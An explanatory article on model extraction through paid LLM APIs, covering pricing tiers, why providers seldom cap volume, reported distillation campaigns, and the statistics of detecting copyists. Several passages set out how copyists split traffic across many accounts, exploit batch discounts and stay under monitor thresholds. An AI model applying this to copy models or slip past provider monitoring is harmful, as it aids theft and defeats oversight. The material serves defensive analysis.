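# Telling malicious API users from ordinary customers under pay-per-use pricing and unlimited traffic

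## How a model can be copied through its own paid API

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through APIs. The customer's software sends text over the internet, and the model runs on the seller's machines and returns an answer. The seller can therefore charge for each use without giving customers the trained model, which is expensive to make.

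A customer who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a second model that does some of what the first one does. This is called model extraction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) were the first to demonstrate it on commercial services, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Ten years later, Anthropic accused three rival laboratories of doing it to its Claude models on an industrial scale. Extraction is awkward to police because the copyist is a paying customer, and many other paying customers send large amounts of similar traffic for reasons the seller is happy with.

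### What the customer pays for

Most sellers of language models use pay-per-use pricing, charging for what the customer sends and receives, with no fixed allowance. The usual unit is the token, a short piece of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Output tokens (what the model writes) usually cost more than input tokens (what the customer sends).

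A customer who sends a 1,500-word document to Claude Opus 5.5 and gets a 750-word summary back uses about 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for this model, so the request costs 2.8 cents and a million such requests cost $28,000. Anthropic halves both rates for work submitted in batches, so a customer who can wait for the results pays $14,000. The same request costs 5.6 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 and less than a tenth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the flagship models on OpenAI's price list.

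Many current models write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI charges for this text at the output rate but does not show it to the customer as part of the answer, so a short reply can cost more than its length suggests. Reasoning traces are also especially good training material because they show the method as well as the result.

### Limits on speed and limits on quantity

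People often confuse two limits that can apply to an API customer. A rate limit restricts how many requests or tokens the customer can use per minute or per day. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to protect against floods of requests, give everyone fair access, and keep the load on its servers manageable. A volume cap restricts the total a customer can buy over a period such as a month, however slowly they use it.

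Anthropic limits both rate and volume, and it caps volume through monthly spending. On the Scale tier, the highest standard tier on its *Rate limits* page, a customer can generate up to 2 million output tokens per minute with Claude Opus 5.5 and spend up to $200,000 a month. At full speed, the output alone would cost $40 a minute, so the customer would reach the spending cap after about three and a half days, and from then on only that cap would restrict use.

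"Unlimited" traffic is a loose description. New Anthropic customers start with monthly spending limits of $500 on the Start tier and $1,000 on the Build tier, and OpenAI sets an approved monthly usage limit for each organisation. But Anthropic moves customers to higher tiers as they build up a history of use, takes requests for higher limits, and sets no monthly spending cap on its Custom tier, where customers negotiate their limits. A company that pays its bills can generally buy more. This matters because a volume cap could in principle end a copyist's collection before it is complete, while a rate limit only slows a patient copyist down.

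### From questions to a copy

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes extraction in three steps. First, the copyist chooses inputs, which may be random, taken from an existing collection of texts, or written to bring out a particular skill. Because every query costs money, the survey limits the copyist to a query budget.

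Next, the copyist sends the inputs through the API and stores the outputs. This produces a long list of pairs (*x*, *M*(*x*)), where *x* is an input and *M*(*x*) is the original model's answer to it.

In the last step, the copyist trains a second model, *M′*, on the pairs. Training adjusts *M′* to minimize the total difference across all pairs between its answer to each *x* and the stored answer *M*(*x*). The copyist may start from scratch or tune a smaller model that already handles language.

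The provider sees only the requests it receives and the answers it returns. The attacker chooses the requests and trains the copy elsewhere. The requests may also come from more than one user. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker made up of several users working together, each holding part of the collection.

How much the copyist needs to collect depends on what sort of copy it is after.

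The most literal kind reproduces the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training has fixed. For simple models this takes nothing more than school algebra. A logistic regression, a common tool for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a borrower will default, takes *d* facts about a case, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + β))

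Rearranged, this becomes ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + β. The copyist chooses *x*, and learns *p* if the API returns the probability along with the verdict. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, the *d* weights in *w* and the constant β. Tramèr and colleagues point out that *d* + 1 random queries are enough, with high probability, to solve for all of them. A lender's model with 20 inputs could be copied with 21 queries, too few for any detector that looks for unusual volume to notice.

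This does not carry over to large language models, which have billions of parameters and APIs that return mostly text. Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to recover a model of that size in full, although attackers can recover some components.

A copyist can also try to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task without recovering its parameters. The copy may have a quite different internal design, as long as it gives the same answers. Tramèr and colleagues use two measures of how often the copy and the original disagree. The first uses inputs resembling the original's training data. The second uses inputs drawn evenly from everything the model could accept, including combinations that never occur in practice. The first usually matters more commercially, because a firm that wants to sort real invoices does not need its copy to match the original on impossible ones.

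With large language models the usual aim is a selection of abilities, and the usual method is distillation: training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is ordinary engineering. As Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes, the leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They can do it with full access to both models, while an outsider has to make do with what the API returns. Distillation becomes a form of extraction when the owner of the first model has not given permission. (The two words do not cover the same ground. Solving equations for the weights of a lender's model is extraction too, and involves no distillation.)

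An outsider rarely needs everything a large model can do. It may want the ability to write code or use software tools, and it can aim its queries accordingly. It can also do more with the answers than train a model to imitate them. Anthropic describes copyists who collected tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward based on how well it did. In one campaign, the copyists had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and used the grades as the reward. Because copyists' requests can take many forms, they are harder to detect.

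### Customers with similar traffic

A heavy legitimate customer sends a lot of traffic, often repetitive, for a permitted purpose. Providers have many such customers and build products for them. Anthropic, for example, accepts up to 100,000 requests in a single batch, a volume that requires automation.

Much of this traffic comes from labelling and document processing. A company may want to attach a category to each of its records, or to extract the date, amount and cause of damage from a decade of insurance claims. Its software sends the same instruction thousands of times and changes only the record at the end. Other customers run evaluations, in which they put a fixed set of test questions to a model and score the answers. OpenAI advises customers comparing models to test them on representative tasks. An evaluation systematically tests what a model can and cannot do, as a copyist's queries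 may. If the customer also has the model grade answers, the requests will look a lot like the grading requests in the campaign that Anthropic described.

Generating synthetic data is even closer to extraction. The customer asks the model to invent examples, such as patient records for testing hospital software or conversations for training another model. Whether that training is allowed depends on which model is being trained. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement expressly lets customers use outputs to customise OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service.

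Coding agents produce another kind of heavy traffic. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete a long task, and each call usually repeats much of the same material, such as the instructions, the files and the results so far. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, that model can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. From the outside, one software company working on one ambitious project could look like many machines working together.

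Finally, some applications pass on other people's requests. A tutoring app or a legal search tool may send the questions of thousands of end users through a single account. OpenAI's agreement permits such applications and holds the customer responsible for what its end users do. But one of those users could be copying the model, and the customer may have little idea what any of them does with the answers.

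### One prompt, two customers

Suppose a consumer group hires a labelling firm to analyse a public collection of 200,000 complaints about online shops. The firm puts this prompt before each complaint: *Read the complaint below. Decide whether it concerns billing, delivery, a faulty product or something else, and explain your decision in two sentences.* Each request, including the complaint, has about 200 input tokens, and each answer has about 100 output tokens. The firm sends all the requests to Claude Opus 5.5 in two batches and pays $280.

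A second company downloads the same public collection, writes the same prompt, sends the same two batches and also pays $280. The consumer group publishes a chart of which shops lose the most parcels, while the second company trains a language model on its 200,000 pairs and offers it for sale as a cheaper substitute for Claude. Only the second company is in breach, because Anthropic's *Commercial terms* bar customers from using the service to train competing AI models. But the two customers' requests and bills are identical, and the training happens on a computer that Anthropic has no access to.

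A customer's purpose can also change after it has collected the outputs. The same OpenAI agreement bars customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, with an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as the customer does not distribute or sell them. The exception covers a retailer that trains such a classifier for its own complaints desk. If the retailer starts selling the classifier a year later, without having sent any new requests, the exception no longer applies, and whether the retailer has broken the agreement depends on whether the classifier competes with OpenAI's products.

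The example is deliberately hard, and a provider normally has more to look at than one customer's prompts. Anthropic gives a sample prompt that casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by complete reasoning. It concedes that the prompt "may seem benign on its own" but argues that the pattern becomes clear once variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The labelling firm might also send many repetitive prompts on a narrow subject, but it would be much less likely to use hundreds of coordinated accounts, so telling the two apart depends heavily on whether a provider can identify which accounts belong together.

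Any detector will miss some malicious accounts and flag some legitimate ones, and three figures describe its results. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious accounts (or requests) that it flags, so a detector that flags 90 of 100 accounts copying the model has a rate of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags, so 50 out of 10,000 is 0.5%. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are malicious, which in this example is 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%. If only ten accounts were copying the model among the same 10,000 legitimate ones, this detector would catch nine of them and still flag 50 legitimate accounts.

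## Business records: why providers seldom cap what a customer may buy

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic start new customers on a low monthly spending limit and raise it as those customers pay. At OpenAI and Google, the limit can reach five or six figures within about a month.

### How the limits rise

The three providers use similar systems of tiers. OpenAI moves a customer up automatically once the customer's total credit purchases pass a threshold. Google also considers the time since the first successful payment, while Anthropic considers usage history and account standing. The Google figures below date from July 2026.

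| Provider | Tier | What the customer needs | Monthly spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Build | $5 in total purchases | $500 |
| OpenAI | Launch | $100 in total purchases | $5,000 |
| OpenAI | Grow | $500 in total purchases | $200,000 |
| Google | Tier 1 | A linked billing account | $250 |
| Google | Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| Google | Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |
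| Anthropic | Start | Automatic placement | $500 |
| Anthropic | Build | Automatic placement | $1,000 |
| Anthropic | Scale | Automatic placement | $200,000 |
| Anthropic | Custom | Negotiation | None |

The thresholds are low compared with the spending they allow. A customer that has bought a total of $500 of credit from OpenAI may then spend up to $200,000 a month.

Rate limits rise with the spending limits. OpenAI allows 1 million tokens per minute with its Astra models on the Build tier and 40 million on the Grow tier. Anthropic's limit on output from Claude Opus 5.5 is five times as high on the Scale tier as on the Start tier. To protect against unexpected charges, Google also limits spending over any ten minutes to $10 on Tier 1 and $200 on the tiers above. A Tier 2 customer spending at the maximum rate would use up a month's allowance in 100 minutes.

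High limits have also become easier to reach. In a September 2025 blog post comparing providers' limits, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic's top tier allowed customers who had spent $400 to use 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. Anthropic now gives customers on its Start tier those same limits for Claude Opus 5.5.

In March 2026, Google announced a monthly cap on each billing account, which it described as similar to those on other platforms (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). It also lowered the spending required to reach higher tiers and made upgrades automatic, so customers can get past the cap faster.

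Customers who outgrow the published tiers can ask for higher limits. Anthropic accepts requests from customers using at least half of their current limits, according to its support pages. OpenAI directs enterprise customers to separate capacity plans if their traffic keeps hitting its limits on sudden growth. Google has a request form but doesn't guarantee an increase.

### What the limits protect

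Several details suggest that the providers designed these limits mainly to share out computing capacity. For example, for most models, Anthropic does not count cached text, which its system has already processed and stored for reuse, towards the limit on input tokens. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute who draws 80% of its input from the cache can therefore send 10 million. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to manage capacity, because reusing stored text takes less computing. It does not restrict how many answers a customer collects, and a copyist who puts the same long instruction before every question benefits as much as anyone.

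OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic may grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer who has reached 1 million input tokens per minute should increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. This gives OpenAI time to adjust to the load but barely limits a customer who can wait, since traffic growing at that pace would reach 40 million tokens per minute in about two and a half hours.

Limits on batches work in much the same way. Anthropic lets a Scale customer have 500,000 batch requests waiting at once, and Google lets a Tier 3 customer queue a billion tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Customers can add more requests as earlier ones finish, so only the spending cap limits the total. Anthropic's half-price rate for batches probably has a similar purpose, since work that can wait can fill machines that would otherwise stand idle. The discount also halves the price of bulk collection for copyists,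 who can usually wait for results.

The spending tiers also seem meant to limit losses from customers who do not really pay. Google says only that its system helps maintain the platform's security and integrity, but a wait of 3 or 30 days after the first payment looks like a precaution against payments that later fail. OpenAI sells API credit in advance, so it lends nothing, but a customer could still prepay with a stolen card. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, the largest balance a customer may hold depends on the customer's usage and payment history. Anthropic explicitly describes the low starting limits for some new accounts as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

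A company that is copying a model passes all of these tests if it has money and a clean payment record, because the tiers measure only whether a customer pays and how much load it creates.

### Free tiers

Providers can be much stricter with people who pay nothing. Google's *Quotas and pricing* page for Gemini CLI, a tool for using Gemini from the command line, lists a limit of 250 requests a day with an unpaid API key, and only to the cheaper Flash models. At that rate, a copyist who wanted a million answers would need almost 11 years. The job of labelling 200,000 complaints described earlier would take more than two years.

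Such a cap costs the provider no direct revenue, because free users were not paying for the extra requests, and it may persuade some of them to start paying. But the cap applies to each account separately, so a thousand free accounts could collect the million answers in four days.

The same labelling job cost $280 on a paid account, below even Anthropic's $500 cap for the Start tier. Someone who wants to copy only one narrow ability of a model may never reach a paid volume cap.

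### Who a cap would hit

In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before such a sale, disclosed a good deal about who pays for Claude and how. The first public version left some third-quarter figures blank. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that an amendment on 2 November filled in most of them.

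Anthropic earns most of its revenue from pay-per-use pricing. In 2025, customers paying by use brought in about $3.8 billion of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft. Subscriptions brought in $789 million. Anthropic expected use-based revenue to remain "the substantial majority" for the foreseeable future, and such revenue made up around 80% of the total in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express (2026).

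A subscriber pays the same however much they use, so the heaviest subscribers are the least profitable and the seller has good reason to cap them. Under pay-per-use pricing, the heaviest users bring in the most money, so the seller has little reason to limit what they buy. Some of Anthropic's large customers have agreed to spend a minimum amount over one or more years.

Anthropic also has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not customers use it. The Indian Express lists minimum commitments of $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Turning away a paying customer therefore saves very little when there is capacity to spare. When demand exceeds supply, Anthropic buys short-term capacity at a higher price, but a rate limit deals with this better than a monthly cap because the problem is too much traffic at one time.

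Revenue is also concentrated among large customers. More than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, according to the investment research firm Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of roughly $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

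A million of the document summaries priced earlier cost $14,000 in batches, so Anthropic would have to cap spending below $14,000 a month to stop a copyist from collecting them within a month on one account. That cap would reduce sales to every one of the more than 1,900 customers that brought in at least $1 million each over the year, or more than $83,000 a month on average. The copyist could still finish by waiting for the next month or opening a second account. Anthropic would probably also need its partners' help to enforce the cap, since 47% of its 2025 sales went through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

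Anthropic's figures are discouraging for a provider that hopes to watch for sudden growth instead of capping volume. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of customers was spending about $900 for every $100 it had spent a year earlier, even after counting those who had cut back or left.

That figure is a total for the group, so it does not show that ninefold growth was typical. If ten customers spent $100 each and only one increased its spending, to $8,100, retention would also be 900%. The number of large customers is better evidence that steep growth was common. It rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, so about 11,000 customers crossed the $100,000 line, some from lower spending and others from nothing. A rule that flagged every customer who crossed it would have left Anthropic with about 11,000 customers to investigate. Some of them may have been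 copying Claude, but a steep rise in spending is weak evidence that any particular one was.

### Splitting traffic across accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI set their limits per organisation, and Google applies its monthly cap per billing account, so a copyist who can open more accounts can buy more. The million summaries cost $28,000 at standard prices. A copyist could split that across 56 Start accounts at $500 each, and each account would look like a small customer.

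Real campaigns have spread their traffic thinly across many accounts. The three that Anthropic described in February 2026 made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each, which would cost less than $19 at 2.8 cents a request. A cap low enough to interrupt an account like that would make the API useless for most businesses.

Low limits on new accounts still help somewhat. A copyist has to open more accounts under a $500 cap than under a $200,000 cap. Each extra account needs its own details and a way to pay, and a large set of accounts gives the provider more chances to notice that they belong together. The inconvenience to honest customers is modest if they can get higher limits quickly, but a copyist can get them quickly too.

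OpenAI advises developers who build applications on its API to set a daily, weekly or monthly usage limit for each of their users, and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. This makes sense for a tutoring app, for example, where the developer has a fair idea of how many questions a student might ask. Choosing a limit is harder for OpenAI and Anthropic, because their customers range from hobbyists to companies that spend millions of dollars a month.

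### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

In its filing, Anthropic also estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Its revenue for those months was $33.242 billion, so the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti put the amount from these customers at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion in *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026).

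The filing does not identify the customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), so this amount should not be read as what copyists paid. Press accounts differ on who the customers were. Vedomosti's headline attributes the money to buyers of "grey access", meaning access through unofficial resellers. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* cites unauthorised resale and use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, including Russia. A Barron's article carried by Mint says the figure probably includes rival AI laboratories training their models on Claude's answers.

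None of these accounts gives a breakdown, so distillation could make up most of the 5% to 7% or very little of it. The categories also overlap. A lab in an unsupported country could buy access from a reseller and train a competing model on the answers, breaking several rules with the same requests.

The estimate also does not give the base rate of violators among customers. It is a share of revenue, so a few hundred large violators could produce the same percentage as a million small ones. It leaves out anyone Anthropic has not caught, including a copyist who still passes for an ordinary customer. EconoTimes reports that the estimate may change as monitoring improves and uncovers activity that Anthropic had missed.

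Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so a violator's payments count as revenue until Anthropic restricts or closes the account. Finding violators takes time, and Anthropic earns more in the short run when enforcement is slow.

Some evidence suggests that this has not stopped Anthropic from enforcing its rules. It expanded its detection systems in August and September 2026 and expects the violators' share of revenue to fall. It warns investors that the effort could reduce revenue and slow growth by an unpredictable amount. It also warns that some users may return through replacement accounts, which would bring back their revenue. *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the November amendment repeated the 5% to 7% estimate but gave no figure for how much of that revenue enforcement might remove.

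Violators pay a large sum, but a company growing this fast could bear to lose it. Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, up $5.4 billion from the quarter before. If violators accounted for 5% to 7% of that quarter's revenue too, they paid between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the increase. A low cap on everyone would put far more money at risk, because it would restrict the large customers who supply 74% of revenue.

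Anthropic has accepted losses of this kind before. In September 2025 it barred companies, wherever they operated, if they were more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China. CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* cites an Anthropic executive who put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", in a year when total revenue was nearly $4.6 billion.

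A stricter Anthropic policy, in force since 12 November 2026, bans the resale of subscriptions through outside proxies, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). Anthropic reserves the right to restrict violators' speed and volume or to cut them off. Such a volume cap spares the 11,900 large customers, but Anthropic must identify the violators before applying it.

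## Theory: what can be inferred from queries alone

Suppose a provider wants to identify copyists using only its customers' queries, without payment details, network addresses or records of which accounts were opened together. Statisticians treat a problem like this as a test between two hypotheses.

The benign distribution, *P*, describes how often ordinary customers send each kind of query, and *Q* describes the same for the copyist. The provider judges queries in batches of *n*, called traffic windows, and has to decide which distribution produced each window. A window can also contain both kinds of traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes such a window as a mixture in which a share ρ of the queries comes from the copyist and the rest from ordinary customers.

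If the provider knew *P* and *Q* exactly, it could divide the window's probability under *Q* by its probability under *P* and flag the window when the ratio was high enough. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that, with the right threshold, no other test makes fewer errors on average. Real providers know *P* only from past traffic and have to guess at *Q*, so their detectors will do worse. Liu and colleagues' detector, for example, only measures how far a new window lies from past ones, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.

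### How many queries a test needs

The total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, written TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any set of queries. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use it to study how well software can recognise AI-written text, and the same inequality applies to queries:

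true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV(*P*, *Q*)

If the distance is 0.1 and the provider accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, no test that looks at a single query can catch more than 11% of copyists.

Judging many queries together makes a copyist much easier to detect. Suppose 10% of an ordinary customer's requests ask the model to explain its reasoning, and 20% of a copyist's do. A single request is weak evidence, but in 1,000 requests the ordinary customer would make about 100 of this kind and the copyist about 200. Chance would rarely move either figure by more than 40, so a cut-off at 150 would separate the two almost perfectly.

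The number of queries needed depends on another measure of distance, the Hellinger divergence:

*h*² = 1 − Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of query type *i* in ordinary and copyist traffic. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a provider needs 1/*h*² queries, up to a constant factor, to get the error below one in ten. The table applies this to a single feature that a query either has or lacks.

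| Ordinary requests with the feature | Copyist's requests with the feature | 1/*h*² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 100 |
| 10% | 11% | about 7,500 |
| 0% | 1% | about 200 |

The gap is one percentage point in both of the last two rows, but the number of queries differs by a factor of almost 40. A behavior that ordinary customers never show is much better evidence of copying than one they show slightly less often than copyists do.

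Mixing in ordinary traffic makes the test harder. If only a share ρ of a window's queries comes from the copyist, the window's total variation distance from ordinary traffic is ρ times what it would be if they all did. At 5%, the distance is a twentieth as large, and the provider may need up to 400 times as many queries. Using windows of 1,500 queries, Liu and colleagues' detector caught every window that came entirely from an attacker, but only 59% of those with a 5% attacker share.

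These formulas assume that queries are drawn independently, but a customer's queries are not. The labelling firm described earlier sent one prompt with 200,000 different complaints attached, so its second request added little information about its purpose. The benign distribution is also an average over very different customers. Given enough requests, a test will distinguish the labelling firm from the average customer, even though the firm isn't a copyist. A provider that compares everyone with the average may therefore become more likely to flag a heavy legitimate customer as it collects more data. It needs to compare copyists with the legitimate customers who most resemble them.

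### Ordinary customers who resemble copyists

In the example of the two companies that analysed the same complaints, the companies sent identical requests. The distance between their requests is zero, so a test's true-positive rate cannot exceed its false-positive rate. A test that flags 90% of copyists like the second company will also flag 90% of labelling firms like the first. Longer records don't help, because they are identical too.

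*Caliber* (2026), which proposes a defence for APIs that return scores, assumes that providers cannot reliably separate extraction from heavy legitimate use, because the volumes and distributions overlap. This is sensible caution when designing a defence, but it is an assumption, and the amount of overlap will vary between providers.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) derives a limit on how often a monitor can detect a campaign that uses many accounts. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, a group of ordinary customers behaves exactly like the campaign. A monitor that detects the campaign with probability *t* will also flag this group with probability *t*, so it will raise false alarms in at least a share π × *t* of weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, *t* can be at most α/π. For example, if α is 1% and such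 a group appears in one week out of five, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

Ordinary customers can make the campaign harder to detect without matching it exactly. Students with the same homework ask similar questions, and a company may run one script from several accounts. According to Khilar, a campaign has to stand out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users in the same week to be detected. In one experiment, groups of 3 or 10 accounts worked through a public set of mathematics questions, as a company might when evaluating a model. These groups set off one of Khilar's detectors in about 80% of weeks, as often as a distillation campaign did.

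A provider that keeps watching can eventually detect even a small difference. Khilar puts the average wait at about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks, where α is the false-alarm rate and *D* measures how much a typical week with the campaign differs from a typical week without it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the wait is about nine weeks if *D* is 0.5 and almost two years if *D* is 0.05. The formula assumes that weeks are independent and that the campaign keeps running, but a copyist who needs only two months of answers would finish long before the expected alarm at *D* = 0.05.

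The mathematics also limits how many questions a copyist can ask about a useful subject without being detected. In Khilar's data, one such subject made up 1.48% of ordinary queries. A campaign of nearly 20,000 queries over twelve weeks would match this share by asking about 291 questions on the subject. By Khilar's calculation, it could add only about 51 more before a monitor that already knew which accounts to watch might detect it. This allowance grows with the square root of the traffic, so four times as many queries would hide only twice as many extra questions. The limit is much looser if the monitor doesn't know which accounts to watch.

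### When copyists are rare

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of them malicious, for a base rate of 0.1%. This rate is invented but plausible, since the 24,000 accounts in the three campaigns that Anthropic described in February would be about 0.06% of its roughly 40 million customers. Suppose also that the test has a true-positive rate of 99%.

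| False-positive rate | Malicious accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |
| 0.01% | 990 | about 100 | about 91% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem. For a base rate *b*, the share of flags that are correct is:

*b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Because *b* is so small, a better true-positive rate hardly helps. Raising it from 99% to 100% in the first row would catch ten more copyists and leave 49,950 legitimate customers under suspicion.

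Computer security has had this problem for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson also concluded, from research on operators in power stations and paper mills, that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. The detector in the second row of the table is wrong about that often when it raises an alarm, despite its low false-positive rate.

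A second check can help if it uses different evidence. Suppose the provider checks the payment details of the 1,989 accounts in the second row, using a test that catches 90% of copyists and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate customers. About 891 copyists and 10 legitimate customers would remain flagged. A second test based on the same queries would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

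The rarity of copyists also affects how many queries a provider needs, but in general it raises the number by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of one over the base rate. Suppose copyists send a certain kind of query 1% of the time and ordinary customers never do. A single such query identifies a copyist, and about 230 queries are enough to catch 90% of copyists, however rare they are. If instead ordinary customers send this kind of query 1% of the time and copyists never do, the provider has to wait until a customer has gone suspiciously long without sending one. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 920 queries to reach the same overall error. Pensia and colleagues use an example like this to show that the number depends on which group is rare.

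### Errors per request and errors per account

A false-positive rate of 0.1% can mean one account in 1,000 or one request in 1,000, and the difference is large for a heavy customer. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, a customer who sends 10,000 of them should expect ten false blocks. If the errors are independent, the chance of avoiding any false block is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

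A provider that suspended accounts after a single flagged request would therefore suspend almost every legitimate customer of this size. A customer who sent only ten requests would have about a 1% chance of suspension. The heavy customer's risk would fall to 1% only if the filter wrongly flagged no more than about one legitimate request in a million.

Errors are probably not independent, since a customer who sends one prompt thousands of times may have every request blocked or none. If the filter blocks everything from one such customer in 1,000 and nothing from the rest, the average is still ten false blocks per customer, but they all fall on one customer, who loses the whole service.

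Counting flags is usually better than reacting to the first one. Suppose a very weak filter flags 0.1% of a legitimate customer's requests and 1% of a copyist's. Over 10,000 requests, the legitimate customer collects about 10 flags and the copyist about 100, so a limit of 40 would separate them well if errors were independent. The rule fails if false flags cluster on particular customers, because a legitimate customer could then exceed the limit.

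Rates for traffic windows also differ in meaning, because a window may contain queries from many accounts. When Liu and colleagues' detector flags a whole window, a provider still has to find out which accounts are responsible.

### When the provider should act

The probability that a customer is malicious doesn't by itself settle what to do. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the customer is malicious, *H* the harm that closing the account would prevent, and *L* the cost of losing a legitimate customer. The provider should close the account when:

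*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *H*).

Suppose closing a copyist's account prevents $20,000 of harm. If losing a small legitimate customer costs $500, the provider should act once *p* exceeds 2.4%. A flag from the test with a 5% false-positive rate puts *p* just below that threshold, while a flag from the 0.1% test puts it well above. If the customer is worth $100,000, the threshold is 83%, and neither flag is enough. The provider can therefore be right to leave a probable copyist alone, or to close an account that is probably innocent, just as Elkan notes that a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

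*H* and *L* are hard to estimate. If a copyist opens a new account the next day, or has already collected most of what it wants, closing the account prevents little harm. Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. Closing a copyist's account also forfeits the profit from its payments, so the provider should subtract that profit from *H*. *L* is much smaller for a customer who appeals successfully and stays than for one who leaves for good.

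A provider can also do something milder than closing the account. If a flag on the $100,000 customer is right about half the time, doing nothing has an expected cost of about $10,000 and closing the account about $50,000. A $200 investigation would cost much less than either if it settled whether the customer was malicious. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers waiting-time policies for responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

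### Copyists who choose their questions

So far *Q* has been fixed, but a copyist can choose what to ask. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) connects this to active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples it wants labelled. This is usually done to save money on human labellers, and a copyist can do it to save money on labels from the provider's API.

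The simplest case is a model that gives one answer below some point on a line and another above it. A program needs on the order of 1/ε random examples to locate that point with error ε, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it chooses the examples itself, because it can keep halving the interval. For an error of one in a thousand, that is about 10 queries instead of roughly 1,000.

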